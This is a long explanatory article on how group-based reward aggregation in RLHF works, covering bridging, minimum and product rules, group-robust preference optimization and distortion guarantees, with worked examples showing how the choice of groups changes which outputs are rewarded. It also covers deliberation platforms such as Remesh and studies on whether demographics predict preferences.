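# Who defines the groups when AI training rewards cross-group agreement

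## What does it mean to reward agreement across groups?

Developers train AI language models partly on human judgments. People compare or rate a model's outputs, and further training steers the model toward the kind they preferred. Most training pools everyone's judgments. A smaller family of methods first divides people into groups, then rewards outputs that every group approves, or trains the model to serve the worst-served group as well as possible. Someone or something has to decide which groups count and who belongs to them, and that decision can change which outputs are rewarded even when the judgments stay the same.

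### From judgments to a trained model

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a general model on good examples of the task. Next they have it write several answers to the same prompt, ask people which they prefer, and use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. Finally they adjust the first model so that its answers get higher scores. Companies usually repeat this cycle with new preference data and updated reward models.

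The middle stage rests on a formula from 1950s statistics, the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂)))

Here r(y) is the score of answer y. Equal scores mean an even split, and a lead of one point means that about 73 percent of choices go to the leader. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. The last stage, in the notation of Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, then maximises

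average r(y) − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's spread of answers has moved from the old one's, and β is the price of moving.

Training against a separate reward model is still current practice, although the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes methods that skip it, most notably Direct Preference Optimization. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses an existing public reward model for this stage instead of one trained on new labels, so it inherits whatever mix of judgments went into that model.

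### What pooling does to disagreement

The Bradley-Terry formula does not account for who made each choice. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives a simple case in which 60 percent of annotators like direct answers and 40 percent like answers with caveats. The best-fitting scores put the direct answer ahead by 0.405, the natural logarithm of 60/40. If the starting model gives either answer equally often, the final stage with β at 1 produces a model that gives the direct answer 60 percent of the time. With β at 0.1, the model gives the direct answer about 98 percent of the time, even though only 60 percent of annotators prefer it.

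Chakraborty and colleagues show more generally that the single reward model that best fits pooled choices reproduces an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) describes the result as a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain the comparisons. A model tuned to please that user can leave real users less satisfied, on average, than they could have been.

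To measure how much this harms a minority, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play annotators from two groups with different preferences and varied the ratio between them. With equal numbers, the pooled reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70 percent of the time. That fell to 49 percent when the first group was twice as large, and to 42 percent at ten to one, which is worse than random guessing. Accuracy for the larger group stayed near 72 percent in both unequal mixes.

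Group size probably doesn't fully explain which groups a reward model serves best. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters, with 20 each preferring concise, detailed or technical answers. One pooled reward model agreed with the best-served group 56.2 percent of the time and with the other two about 40 and 41 percent. The paper calls the best-served group the majority, but the groups were the same size, so size alone can't explain the gap. In one dialogue experiment in *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), the larger group had the lower average reward. Counting members may therefore misidentify the worst-served group, so helping that group requires measuring how well the model serves each one.

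### Bridging and group-fair objectives

Bridging comes from the debate about social media feeds. Platforms mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and Ovadya (2022), in *Bridging-Based Ranking*, argued that this rewards people who stir up division. He proposed rewarding content "that leads to positive interactions across diverse audiences" instead. In his example, there is a green party and a blue party. Under bridging, a green reader's feed starts with the one post that members of both parties actively liked, even though nobody in the green party wrote it. He adds in a footnote that the system needs some model of society's divides, and the rest of the proposal depends on this.

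*Bridging Systems*, which develops the idea, describes the goal as more mutual understanding and trust across divides, which it says does not mean making everyone believe the same things. Software can't observe trust directly, so it needs a proxy. One candidate is "diverse approval", meaning approval from people who would normally disagree. The paper treats diverse approval as a heuristic. It is thought to accompany understanding, but that doesn't show that it produces understanding. AI training rewards the proxy, so bridging there means scoring an output higher when people who usually disagree both approve of it.

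Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, extended the idea from ranking to training. Their proposal is for Community Notes, the system on X in which users write and rate notes that add context to posts. They suggest training a reward model to predict how different types of users would rate a note, combining the predictions into a bridging score, and using that score as the reward. They also expect that a model that maximises only this score would settle into a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that one AI writer produced 52 percent of the notes that X showed broadly in June 2026. One of that writer's two writing models had extra training on Community Notes data.

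A group-fair objective starts from each group's results. The method in *MaxMin-RLHF* fits one reward model per group and then looks for the language model that maximises

(lowest average reward in any group) − β × (distance from the starting model)

In each round, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the model in that group's favour. Chakraborty and colleagues tried this on film reviews, with 80 percent of the preference data favouring positive sentiment and 20 percent favouring brevity. Pooled training produced positive but wordy text, while their method produced positive, short text. This was an easy test, because a review can be both positive and short. In a larger experiment judged by GPT-4, their model beat the starting model 57.5 percent of the time by one group's standards and 60 percent by the other's. The model from pooled training on an even mix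 beat it 56 and 52 percent of the time. The comparison used 50 prompts, so the eight-point difference for the second group is weak evidence.

Bridging and group-fair objectives can favor different models. A model can satisfy a group-fair objective by alternating which group it pleases, but this doesn't improve its bridging score. With two groups and two prompts, for example, one model might please 90 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second on the first prompt, and do the reverse on the second prompt. Another might get 45 percent approval from both groups on both prompts. The first model averages 50 percent approval in each group, so it scores higher on an objective based on group averages. Bridging scores each answer separately, and each of the first model's answers pleases only 10 percent of one group, so the second model scores higher.

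### The minimum rule and the product rule

Two simple rules turn group approval into a score. Both start from the approval rate of output y in group g:

a(g, y) = (members of g who approve y) / (all members of g)

The minimum rule scores y by its lowest approval rate in any group. The product rule multiplies the rates:

minimum score = min over g of a(g, y)

product score = a(1, y) × a(2, y) × … × a(k, y)

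Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, in *The Structure of Bridging*, trace the minimum rule to Remesh and the product rule to Polis, two online platforms for public deliberation. The product is the chance that, if one person is drawn at random from each group, all of them approve.

The minimum and product rules can disagree even when the groups are fixed. Blair and colleagues give an example in which 100 voters are split into groups of 70 and 30, and 60 of the voters approve a statement. The minimum rule scores the statement highest when 60 percent of each group approves, which is 42 people in the large group and 18 in the small one. The product rule gives that split 0.36, but it gives about 0.43 when 30 people in each group approve, which is three-sevenths of the large group and everyone in the small one. The second split scores higher because the product rule counts pairs of approvers from opposite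 groups, and 30 × 30 makes more pairs than 42 × 18.

Both rules belong to a larger family that Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, borrowed from welfare economics. Their reward model predicts how far each person will agree with a draft consensus statement, and a formula with one dial, α, combines the n predictions u:

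W = [(1/n) × Σ u^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

At α = 0 this is the plain average. As α approaches 1 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks outputs exactly as the product rule does for a fixed set of groups, and as α grows without limit it becomes the minimum. Bakker and colleagues applied it to individuals in small discussion groups, so they did not need to sort people into camps. When they tested different values of α with human participants, they found no reliable difference in average or minimum agreement. A choice of rule that matters a great deal in theory can therefore have effects that are hard to detect in a particular experiment.

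### Four decisions inside "the groups"

An axis is a characteristic used to divide people, such as party, age or country. A partition is a division that puts each person in exactly one group. The same axis can be partitioned in different ways. For example, age can be split into two groups or seven, and crossing age with party gives a finer partition.

Membership, meaning where each person falls on the axis, is a separate decision. Designers who choose party as the axis still have to determine who is on the left by asking people, looking it up or guessing, and each method will misplace somebody.

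Pooled training weights groups by their share of the data, while the minimum and product rules ignore size, so five people can count for as much as ninety-five. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that under equal weighting, splitting one perspective into two can raise its influence although no opinion has changed. Under the product rule, for example, splitting a like-minded group in half makes its approval rate enter the multiplication twice. Under the minimum rule, splitting a like-minded group has no effect. Splitting a divided group can lower a score but never raise it, because the group's approval rate is an average of its parts' rates, and at least one of those must be at or below the average.

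Finer groups also require more data, as Wu and Bodhwani stress. Five yes-or-no characteristics produce 32 groups, so 100 raters would average about three per group.

### One hundred raters, three answers

Suppose 100 people rate three answers to the same prompt, 25 from each combination of party and age. (Half of 25 is not a whole number of people, but doubling every cell changes none of the rates.)

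| Raters | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, young | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Left, old | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| Right, young | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Right, old | 40% | 40% | 50% |

A and B each have 60 percent approval overall, and C has 50 percent. The young and the old disagree about A, the left and the right disagree about B, and every group is lukewarm about C.

If the groups are parties, the left's approval rate for A is the average of 80 and 40, which is 60 percent, and the right's is the same. For B the left stands at 80 percent and the right at 40. The minimum rule therefore gives A 60, B 40 and C 50, and A wins. The other rows follow in the same way:

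| Groups | Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Minimum | 60% | 40% | 50% | A |
| Ages | Minimum | 40% | 60% | 50% | B |
| Four cells | Minimum | 40% | 40% | 50% | C |
| Parties | Product | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | A |
| Ages | Product | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.25 | B |
| Four cells | Product | 0.1024 | 0.1024 | 0.0625 | A and B tie |

The votes are the same in every partition in the table, but under the minimum rule each answer wins in one of them. A model trained on that reward would learn to write like A, B or C depending on which partition was chosen before anyone read an answer. An average weighted by group size would score the answers 60, 60 and 50 under every partition, so the sensitivity to grouping comes from the rules that reward agreement.

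With four cells, the choice of rule also changes which option wins. C wins under the minimum but comes last under the product. The product lets high approval among the young make up for low approval among the old. As α rises on Bakker and colleagues' scale, C overtakes the other two somewhere between 3 and 4. Few people are likely to have a firm opinion about which side of that point is fair.

Errors in assigning raters to groups can undo the designers' choice of axis. Suppose the designers group raters by party but guess each rater's party from clues that track age. If they misclassify half of the older left-wing raters as right-wing and half of the younger right-wing raters as left-wing, all three answers score 50 percent under the minimum rule. With more errors of this kind, B wins, as it would if the designers had grouped raters by age, even though the groups are still labeled by party.

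The example also treats every percentage as exact. If the 100 raters are a sample of a larger public, a rate of 50 percent in a cell of 25 raters has a standard error of ten points, which is as large as C's lead in the four-cell row.

### Where groups come from

Designers can name the groups in advance, raters can report their own membership, or an algorithm can infer the groups from past ratings. Real systems can combine these methods, as when a designer picks the axis and people then report their place on it.

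## What happens when designers name the groups?

In the simplest arrangement, designers list the groups before training, and every human judgment is labeled with a group. (MaxMin-RLHF infers its groups instead.) The algorithm then only has to work out how well the model serves each group on the list. The training doesn't test whether the list matches people's actual disagreements.

### Group Robust Preference Optimization

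Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, start from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), in which each answer's score comes from the language model itself rather than from a reward model:

score(y) = β × log(new model's probability of y / starting model's probability of y)

The score is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made the answer less likely. The Bradley-Terry formula converts two scores into P, the predicted probability that a person prefers the chosen answer to the rejected one. Each group g then has a loss:

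L(g) = average of −log P over all of g's comparisons

At the start every score is zero, so P is one half and every group's loss is 0.69. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the whole dataset. Group Robust Preference Optimization minimises the largest group loss, L(g), so lowering any other group's loss does not improve its objective.

To do this, the algorithm keeps a weight w(g) for each group, and the weights add up to one. In each step it draws one comparison at random and multiplies the weight of that comparison's group by

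exp(η × loss × N / N(g))

where η is a step size, N is the number of comparisons in the dataset and N(g) is the number from that group. It rescales the weights so that they add up to one again. Then it adjusts the model toward the chosen answer, by an amount proportional to w(g) × N / N(g). The factor N / N(g) makes up for the fact that comparisons from small groups come up less often.

Each group's weight reflects its accumulated losses. Suppose two groups of equal size have constant losses of 0.9 and 0.5, η is 0.25, and both weights start at 0.5. One draw from each group moves the weights to 0.55 and 0.45, and ten draws from each move them to 0.88 and 0.12. In a real run, the extra weight would reduce the first group's loss, and the gap between the weights would stop growing once the losses were equal.

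The prompt also includes the group's name, so the model can answer differently for different groups. The objective is therefore group-fair but involves no bridging, since the model can do well by giving Nigerians and Japanese people opposite answers. Including the name also limits the effect of the weights. A model with unlimited data and capacity could learn each group's preferences separately and would reach the same result whatever the weights. (Ramesh and colleagues prove a version of this for the reward-maximising form of the problem.) The weights matter when one model lacks the capacity to fit every group well, or when one group's preferences are harder to learn.

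The researchers tested the method on real opinions, using a survey dataset that records how people in each country answered 2,554 multiple-choice questions on politics, religion, media and other subjects. They picked five countries and trained Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, on 572 examples from Nigeria, 570 from Egypt, 376 from India, 309 from China and 712 from Japan. Each prompt asked for the opinion of people in a named country. The chosen answer was the country's most popular option, and the rejected answer was another option picked at random. Over five runs, a squared-loss version of the method had lower worst-country loss and higher worst-country accuracy than the same training without group weights. It also narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served countries.

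The weights rose for the second and fifth groups. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data of any country. Both groups had low accuracy before preference training, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to the base model.

In Ramesh and colleagues' simulations, when two groups differed only in size, weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size did almost as well as the method's adaptive weights. The adaptive weights had a clearer advantage when one group's preferences were also harder to learn. In some simulations, though, the squared-loss version lowered the worst-group loss but chose worse answers for the worst-served group than ordinary training did, apparently because of overfitting. Ramesh and colleagues say the method offers no significant advantage when groups have similar amounts of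 data and their preferences are about equally hard to learn.

Ramesh and colleagues call their method GRPO, but the abbreviation more often stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm. In that algorithm, a "group" is a batch of answers that the model writes to the same prompt, not a group of people, and the algorithm compares the answers' rewards with one another. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the abbreviation in this second sense. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) seems to use it in both senses.

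### Which axis, and where to cut it

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) show in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* how much can depend on which trait designers use to group raters. They had the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rate six answers to why the sky is blue while playing sixteen personas that differed in age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. They then measured the correlation between each possible group's preferences and those of the whole sample. It was 0.996 for both age groups, but −0.115 for personas without a technical background. Designers who divided these raters by age would have found almost no disagreement between the groups. The raters were a language model playing personas, so the results are weak evidence of how real people divide, but designers who choose a trait before looking at any judgments run the same risk of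 missing disagreement.

Designers can also group people by where they gather. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *COMPO*, chose 187 Reddit forums by hand, including 71 on science, 63 on politics and 5 on history. If a later comment had at least twice as many upvotes as an earlier one, they counted it as the forum's preferred answer. Giving a reward model the name of the forum a question came from raised its accuracy from 63.3 to 64.5 percent for forums on gender and sexuality, and from 66.1 to 66.2 percent for science. On this measure, the forum's name therefore carried only a little information about preferences. The same person can vote in several forums, so these groups can overlap.

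After designers choose an axis, they still have to decide where to divide it. Liu and colleagues used American survey data to compare two groups on each of three axes. For education, they compared college graduates with people who had a high school diploma or less, leaving out people with some college but no degree. For religion, they compared evangelical Protestants with everyone else, which put Catholics, Muslims and atheists in the same group.

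Liu and colleagues also kept only the questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. Of 1,498 questions, that left 200 for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. Even on many of these, the two groups' answers were distributed similarly, and the researchers point out that comparing only the most common answers can make the groups look further apart than they are.

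### Splits inside a named group

A coarse group can hide people whom the model serves badly. Suppose the designers name two countries and score the model by its approval rate in the worse one. In the first country, 80 percent of people live in cities and 20 percent in the countryside. The designers then consider a change to the model:

| People | Approval before | Approval after |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1, cities | 90% | 90% |
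| Country 1, countryside | 10% | 0% |
| Country 1, everyone | 74% | 72% |
| Country 2, everyone | 70% | 72% |
| Worst country | 70% | 72% |

The worst-country figure rises by two points, so the objective favors the change, even though nobody in the countryside approves of the model anymore. If the designers had named cities and countryside as separate groups, the lowest approval rate would have fallen from 10 percent to zero, and the objective would have rejected the change.

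In the five-country experiment, the split within a country disappears even earlier, when Ramesh and colleagues create the training examples. They counted only each country's most popular option as the chosen answer, so on a yes-or-no question a country divided 51 to 49 produces the same training example as a unanimous one.

Keeping the minority's answers in the data doesn't solve the problem by itself. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, built artificial dialogues in which the preferred opinions matched the distribution of survey answers within the United States, Pakistan or South Africa. When they trained models with ordinary DPO, the score gap between chosen and rejected answers grew for the majority's preferences. The gap was negative for the least common opinions and became more negative, meaning the model moved further toward the answers this minority had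 rejected. Their method trains the model first to predict how opinions are distributed within the country, and then to write an answer that fits one of those opinions.

Errors inside a group can also cancel out. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical question with two options and two subgroups of equal size. In one subgroup 80 percent of people choose option A, and in the other 20 percent do. A model that has the subgroups backwards predicts 20 and 80 percent. Its prediction for the total population is

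½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.5

which is exactly right, and so is its 0.5 for option B. In each subgroup it is wrong by 60 percentage points. A developer who checked only the total would report a perfect match.

The obvious remedy is to name finer groups, but this requires more training data. In Brodkey and colleagues' analysis, the main part of the error for a group is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training users in it. To get the same guarantee for a group that makes up 1 percent of users as for one that makes up 10 percent, designers therefore need a training set ten times as large.

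One algorithm reduces the data needed by letting groups overlap. It keeps one mix of answers for each named group rather than for each combination of groups, and blends the mixes for a person who belongs to several. Designers can then name women and people over 45 as groups without collecting enough data on women over 45 to give them their own mix. The guarantee covers only the two named groups, so the algorithm could still work badly for women over 45.

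### How much each group counts

Ordinary pooled training on the five-country data would give Japan 28 percent of the weight and China 12 percent. Equal weights would give each country 20 percent, while weighting by population would give China more than ten times Japan's weight. Wu and Bodhwani note that subgroup figures add up to the population's figure only if each subgroup counts by its share of the population, so equal weights describe an imaginary public in which every group is the same size. Designers may want that, but they should say that they are making this choice.

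Minimising the worst group's loss avoids fixed weights, but it can lower average performance. Ramesh and colleagues therefore offer a compromise:

(1 − χ) × (weighted average of the groups' losses) + χ × (largest loss in any group)

At χ = 0 only the average counts, and at χ = 1 only the worst group does. The designers choose both χ and the weights in the average, and the paper leaves open how to set χ for a particular use.

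Srewa and colleagues used the same survey as Ramesh and colleagues, treated each country in it as one group, and substituted a small predictor for each country's people. They compared four ways of combining the countries' rewards: taking the lowest, taking the highest, taking the plain average, and using an adaptive formula meant to favor countries that the model had served badly so far.

In one test, the model ranked answer options and earned points for putting them in the right positions. In the paper's table, the worst-served country scores 0.45 under the adaptive formula, 0.44 under the lowest reward, 0.47 under the average and 0.45 under the highest. The paper's text lists 0.61 as the worst-served country's score under the adaptive formula, but in the table that number is the average across countries. Based on the table, the choice of rule hardly affected the worst-served country's score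 in this test.

A group's share of the training data is also a poor guide to its influence on the finished model. Liu and colleagues trained three open models on opinion questions, varying one group's share of the answers from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. They counted how often each model's answers matched each group's most common answer. On questions covered in training, agreement with the group that supplied more of the answers exceeded that group's share of the data by an average of 5.5 to 14.2 percentage points, depending on the model and the trait used to define the groups. For party the average was about 12 points, so a 70 percent share of Democratic answers in the data would produce about 82 percent agreement with Democrats.

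On questions the training had not covered, the models still leaned toward the larger share of the data, but in eight of the nine combinations of model and axis they leaned less, on average, than the data did. The amplification also mostly went away when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

### Comparing each group with its own best outcome

The worst-group loss has another weakness when some groups are more divided than others. If 60 percent of a group prefer one answer and 40 percent prefer the other, no model can bring that group's loss below 0.67. In a group divided 95 to 5, the loss can fall to 0.20. Suppose the two losses are now 0.68 and 0.60. The algorithm concentrates on the more divided group because its loss is larger, even though that loss can fall by only about 0.01 and the other group's could fall by 0.40.

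Brodkey and colleagues make this objection in general terms, and their method compares each group with its own best outcome:

distortion(g) = (g's average satisfaction with the best fixed mix of answers for g) / (g's average satisfaction with what the model gives its members)

A fixed mix gives everyone in the group the same chance of each answer. A distortion of 1 means that the model does as well as the best such mix, and 1.25 means that the best mix would have given the group 25 percent more satisfaction. With enough comparisons, their algorithm guarantees that every named group's distortion is at most about

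(b/2) × (e^b + 1) / (e^b − 1)

where b measures how reliably people choose the answer that satisfies them more. The limit is 1.08 at b = 1 and 2.07 at b = 4. It gets worse as choices become more reliable because a person who always picks the better answer never reveals how much better it is.

The guarantee assumes that the designers fix the groups before training and that everyone belongs to at least one, which they can ensure by including a group that contains everybody. The system must also have data on each user's memberships, both during training and whenever it answers. A chatbot with user accounts might have some of this information, but an anonymous one mostly wouldn't.

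Brodkey and colleagues also tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with groups that included women, people aged 45 or older and people who work from home. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. The worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with a standard method that learns one mix for everyone from pooled preferences. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, so the standard method left the worst-served group worse off than random choice did.

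These results came from simulated choices that always followed the ratings, a case the theory's guarantees don't cover. The researchers chose the groups by judgment after exploring the data, partly based on how much each group disagreed with the full sample. They call the study exploratory. A different list of groups might have shown a smaller advantage.

### The case for named groups and the case against

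Outsiders can check a claim about a named group. If a developer reports that a model serves Egyptians as well as it serves Japanese people, anyone with the money for a survey can test that. Claims about a group that exists only inside an algorithm are much harder to check. Wu and Bodhwani likewise credit explicit labels with making it clear who is being compared.

Designers can also base named groups on decisions a society has already made. Discrimination law in many countries lists characteristics such as sex, race and religion, and designers who adopt such a list rely less on their own sense of which divisions matter. A group with a history of mistreatment may be too small, or too varied in its tastes, for an algorithm to find in the ratings, so it gets protection only if somebody names it. Brodkey and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Latham and Moharrami that uses named groups. It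 sets a minimum level of satisfaction for each protected group and does as well as it can for the whole population within those limits.

The main objection is that the list of groups reflects the designers' view of society. Dividing people into "Evangelical Protestants and all others" is reasonable for some questions about American politics but strange for most other purposes. A training objective built on that division would treat it as the only religious one. Wu and Bodhwani add that a label doesn't explain why a particular person holds a view, and that its meaning can change from one survey or social setting to another. A model that receives the label may also rely on stereotypes and exaggerate differences that are small among real members. Wu and Bodhwani conclude that labels are most defensible for defining and auditing a population, and that nobody should treat them as representing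 a group's one true viewpoint.

These objections seem stronger against training on named groups than against using them to check results. An auditor who picks an unhelpful axis can repeat the analysis with another, but a developer who has trained on the wrong groups may find the effect hard to remove. When Liu and colleagues took models that already leaned toward one party and trained them further with DPO on evenly balanced data, the lean changed little. Further training on example answers restored the balance, but some training sequences that included Group Relative Policy Optimization could not restore it with any mix of data.

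## What happens when people report their own group?

Designers can ask people which groups they belong to instead of guessing. Participants fill in a short form, and software uses the answers to compute each group's approval rate. If people answer honestly, this places them in the right groups. But designers still decide which traits define the groups, because they write the questions and usually the list of possible answers.

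### How Remesh forms groups

Remesh, an online platform for large group discussions, collects demographic answers from participants as they join. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which a moderator then sends an open question, everyone writes a reply, and participants vote on a sample of one another's replies. Nobody has time to vote on all of them, so an algorithm predicts the missing votes from the ones people cast. Remesh combines the cast and predicted votes with the self-reported demographics to calculate each group's approval rate, and the minimum rule ranks the replies.

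### The peacebuilders' dialogue

From April to July 2024, Konya's team and the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of peacebuilding organisations, ran a series of Remesh dialogues with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian civil society peacebuilders. GPT-4 merged the best-scoring replies into clearly worded statements. The project didn't train a model, but the organisers had to make the same decisions about groups that a training objective requires, and they explained their reasons.

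The organisers used three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. They rejected the obvious division into Israelis and Palestinians because Palestinian citizens of Israel might not fully identify with either. Under the minimum rule, having a separate group gave these citizens real power. Suppose that 45 of 50 Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza agree with a statement, but only 6 of 20 Palestinian citizens of Israel do. A single Palestinian group would have an approval rate of 73 percent, whereas with separate groups the lowest rate would be 30 percent.

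Konya and colleagues list three considerations for choosing which demographics to ask about. The first is whether people are likely to divide along that demographic line on the subject under discussion. Organisers also need some answers to check who took part, even if they never use those answers to score statements. Finally, participants have to stay anonymous, which limits how much organisers can ask.

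The organisers expected the sides to send unequal numbers and didn't want to turn anyone away. The minimum rule handles this because it compares rates instead of counts. If 76 of 80 people on one side and 4 of 20 on the other support a statement, it has 80 percent support overall but scores 20 percent. Adding 800 people with the same views to the larger side wouldn't change the score. Giving the sides equal influence does give each person on the smaller side more influence, since one vote moves the smaller side's rate by 5 points and the larger side's by 1.25.

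Each constituency first held its own dialogue, and about 120 people then joined a common one. It ended with a vote on the finished statements, and none of the votes were predicted. All five demands to world leaders won at least 90 percent agreement on every side, and participants ranked "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first. Four messages to people in the region won at least 92 percent on every side, and a fifth, which called for an end to the occupation and settlement expansion, won at least 84 percent.

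These are high figures for a vote held during a war, but the participants were volunteers who already worked for peace. Konya and colleagues warn against reading the results as the views of either public. They also published only selected results and had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much the ranking method contributed. They acknowledge that vague statements attract agreement more easily than concrete ones. A government would have to do less to "Recognize both sides' trauma" than to agree on a border.

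### How one small group can veto a statement

The organisers also used the minimum rule earlier, to pick out promising replies before GPT-4 merged them. They worried about applying it to many demographic segments at once, such as age, gender and religiosity. A reply might bridge the main divide and still fail because the software predicted, perhaps wrongly, that one subgroup would dislike it.

They therefore added a second measure, the algorithm behind Community Notes, which infers a dividing line from the votes without using the demographic answers. A reply went forward if it passed either test, so the second test could let through a reply that failed the first because of one subgroup's estimate, but it could not block a reply that passed the first.

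Their worry holds even when every vote is real. Suppose that 60 percent of people in each of 12 groups approve of a statement, and that designers sample 20 people from each group. The standard error of one group's observed rate is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 20) = 0.11

By the normal approximation, the lowest of 12 independent results falls on average 1.63 standard errors below the true value:

0.60 − 1.63 × 0.11 = 0.42

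The statement therefore scores about 42 percent under the minimum rule, although no group's true approval is below 60. Dividing the same 240 people more or less finely changes the expected score:

| Number of groups | People in each | Standard error | Expected lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 4.5 points | 57% |
| 3 | 80 | 5.5 points | 55% |
| 6 | 40 | 7.7 points | 50% |
| 12 | 20 | 11.0 points | 42% |
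| 24 | 10 | 15.5 points | 30% |

If the designers rejected any statement with less than 50 percent approval in at least one group, they would reject this one about 80 percent of the time with 12 groups and about 8 percent with three.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because chance lowers some scores more than others. A second statement with 90 percent approval in eleven groups and 50 percent in the twelfth would have an expected score of about 50 percent, since only the twelfth group is likely to come last. More often than not it would beat the first statement, even though the twelfth group likes it less than any group likes the first. If developers used such scores as a reward, they would need more raters per group, since training on more outputs wouldn't remove this bias.

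The calculation assumes that the 20 people are a random sample of a larger group and that each casts a real vote. When the algorithm predicts votes instead, it can make the same mistake about a whole subgroup, and then the rate will be wrong even if the subgroup is large.

Wu and Bodhwani suggest partial pooling for small groups, which means pulling each group's observed rate toward the overall rate. A simple version is

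adjusted rate = w × (group's rate) + (1 − w) × (overall rate)

w = V / (V + 0.012)

where V is the true variance between groups and 0.012 is the sampling variance for 20 people. If the groups' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, V is 0.01 and w is 0.45. An observed 42 percent then becomes 52 percent. The drawback is that the formula treats a group that really objects in the same way as one whose sample was unlucky. Designers who wanted to protect small groups would be weakening their objections. They also have to estimate or assume V, and Wu and Bodhwani ask that anyone who pools in this way make the assumptions explicit.

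### How well do demographics stand in for preferences?

Chance would matter less if demographic groups differed greatly in what they approve. On many rating tasks they don't seem to.

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, trained a language model to predict people's ratings in six datasets and varied the information it received about each person. In one condition it received only demographics, and in another it received a "value profile", a short description of the person's values that a second model generated from some of their earlier ratings. The researchers measured how much each kind of information improved predictions for people who weren't in the training data.

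Demographics generally improved predictions only slightly, and the improvement was not statistically significant. The exception was a survey of American political opinion, where party and ideology were highly predictive and demographics beat value profiles. In the four largest datasets, value profiles kept more than 70 percent of the useful information in the earlier ratings. Dividing people into two groups based on value profiles also predicted their judgments of toxic language better than grouping them by country did. The comparison gives value profiles an advantage, though, because they come from the person's answers to similar questions. A designer needs those answers before using the method, whereas a demographic form takes a minute to fill out.

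Demographics, and personal information in general, helped less in PRISM, a 2023 dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and rated the replies. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used 29,347 of these ratings to predict which of two replies a person would rate higher. A model that treated everyone alike was right 65.8 percent of the time. Adding demographics and experience with language models lowered its accuracy by 0.55 percentage points (95 percent interval, 0.26 to 0.85), while adding the most helpful personal information raised it by 0.13 points. Switching to a better model that also used no personal information raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

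Chen and colleagues still found stable differences in what individuals preferred, especially in how much they rewarded long replies. On the study's scale, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation across people of 0.17, so some people cared about length several times as much as others. But most participants had only about six conversations, too few to estimate any one person's weight well.

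Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the same question with live models in *PRISM-X*. They invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four models without knowing which was which. One was a generic model, the second had extra training on everybody's preferences, and the third also adapted to each person's. Participants preferred both of these trained models to the generic one, but the personal version was only marginally better than the pooled one. The fourth model received a description of the user in its prompt, with only demographics for some participants and also a summary of their past preferences for others. Adding the summary made minimal difference, and both models with extra training beat the prompted model whichever description it received.

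In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) tested whether raters' traits explained how they rated offensive or hateful comments, while allowing each rater to be stricter or more lenient overall. In the two datasets they analysed in full, with 262 and 1,385 raters, no trait had a reliable effect by itself, but some traits mattered for particular comments. For example, hateful words affected older raters' judgments of offensiveness more than younger raters'. Designers who group raters by age for every prompt would therefore mostly record noise, and would find a real division on only a minority of prompts.

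Other studies do find demographic differences in what people want from AI. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) read what the 1,500 PRISM participants wrote when asked how an AI should behave. Men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than women to ask for warmth or friendliness. People with a graduate or professional degree were 10.7 points more likely to ask for truthfulness and 11.2 points less likely to ask for politeness. These results come from regressions that the researchers call exploratory, and that tested many combinations of traits and values.

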